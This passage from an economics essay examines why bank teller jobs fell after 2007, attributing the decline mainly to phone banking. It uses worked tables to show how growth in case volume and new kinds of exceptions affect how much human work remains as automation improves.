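The number of tellers fell by about 44% between 2007 and 2025, far more than the change of measure can explain. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, blames the smartphone. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a similar reason. People who bank online and deposit cheques by phone visit their branch less often, and banks have been closing branches.

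The timing fits only roughly. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, but large American banks began accepting cheques by phone only around 2010, and a tenth of the teller jobs had already gone by May 2011. The financial crisis is a more likely cause of that first drop. Phone and online banking better explain the much larger fall since then, especially as the economy grew for most of that time.

A cash machine took over one of the teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch for the others. Phone banking removed the reason to come at all, so tellers lost the exceptions along with the routine work. A customer who pays by phone doesn't need banknotes, so nobody has to count them or examine a damaged one. A customer who photographs a cheque at home turns it the right way round, which a worker used to do.

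Phone banking has its own exceptions, such as customers who get locked out of their accounts or send money to a fraudster. Call centres handle most of these, so the fall in teller jobs overstates how much human work has disappeared. Some tellers also now work through video kiosks, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics says let a teller in one place serve customers at several branches. This saves staff in the same way as pooling the attendants at two self-checkout areas.

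Banks have cut teller jobs partly by hiring fewer people. Job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two thirds since 2010, much more than the number of tellers, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

### How growth can cancel out the improvement

A falling exception rate reduces the number of exceptions only if the number of cases doesn't grow too fast:

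Exceptions next year = exceptions this year × (1 + growth in cases) × (1 − share of exceptions removed)

Suppose a firm handles a million cases a year and people settle 10% of them. Each year's improvements remove half of the remaining exceptions.

| Year | Exception rate | Exceptions if volume stays the same | If volume grows 50% a year | If volume doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
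| 1 | 5% | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 25,000 | 56,250 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 12,500 | 42,188 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.31% | 3,125 | 23,730 | 100,000 |

If volume doubles every year, the firm needs as many people in year 5 as it did at the start, even though the machine settles 99.7% of cases by then. It may need more, because the exceptions that remain tend to be the difficult ones. If volume grows by 50% a year and the average exception takes 20% longer each year, human hours fall by only 10% a year (0.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.9).

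A supermarket chain won't double in size in a year, as a new taxi service might, and it probably won't halve its exceptions every year either. If it removes 5% of them and gets 5% more customers, the total number of exceptions stays almost the same.

Over a long period, productivity can easily grow faster than demand. In Marx's time, according to figures collected by Langlois, one person could mind four pin-making machines, which together made nearly 600,000 pins a day. By 1980 one person could mind 24 faster machines and make about 6 million. To keep the same number of people minding machines, the pin makers would have had to sell about ten times as many pins.

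### What would show that exceptions had levelled off?

An exception rate that is falling towards zero can look much like one that will soon stop falling. Two firms might both start with an exception rate of 8% and remove half of their existing exceptions every year, while at one of them new products and new kinds of fraud also add one percentage point a year.

| Year | No new kinds of exception | New kinds add one point a year |
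|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.75% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2.2% |

The firm that keeps getting new kinds of exception will never get below 2%, because at that rate it gains exceptions as fast as it removes them. Both firms could report good progress after one year, and it would take another two or three years to be confident that they differ.

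A firm would need several years of figures for a similar mix of cases, including any that contractors handled, to tell whether its exception rate had levelled off. It would also have to keep the same rules for when the machine hands a case to a person, or adjust the figures for any changes. Otherwise the rate could fall because more of the machine's mistakes were going through uncaught, or because the firm had turned away its most difficult customers.

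The firm should also record why each case went to a person. If most exceptions are of kinds it hadn't seen a year earlier, training on old cases won't lower the exception rate much further. If the same kinds keep coming back, the obstacle is more likely to be a law or something the firm can address, either a missing connection to another system or a decision that the next improvement isn't worth the money.

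Low exception rates are hard to measure. With 100,000 cases and an exception rate of 0.1%, a firm would expect about 100 exceptions, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 80 to 120. The firm couldn't reliably detect a 10% fall in the rate from one year to the next. The self-checkout rates that retailers gave in 2021 don't show change over time either, because they cover different shops at one time.

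A rate that has been flat for years can start falling again, for instance when AI becomes reliable enough to do several neighbouring steps without a check between them. A new process can have the same effect. In 2007 the number of bank tellers had been stable or rising for more than two decades, and nothing in the figures showed that customers would soon stop visiting branches.
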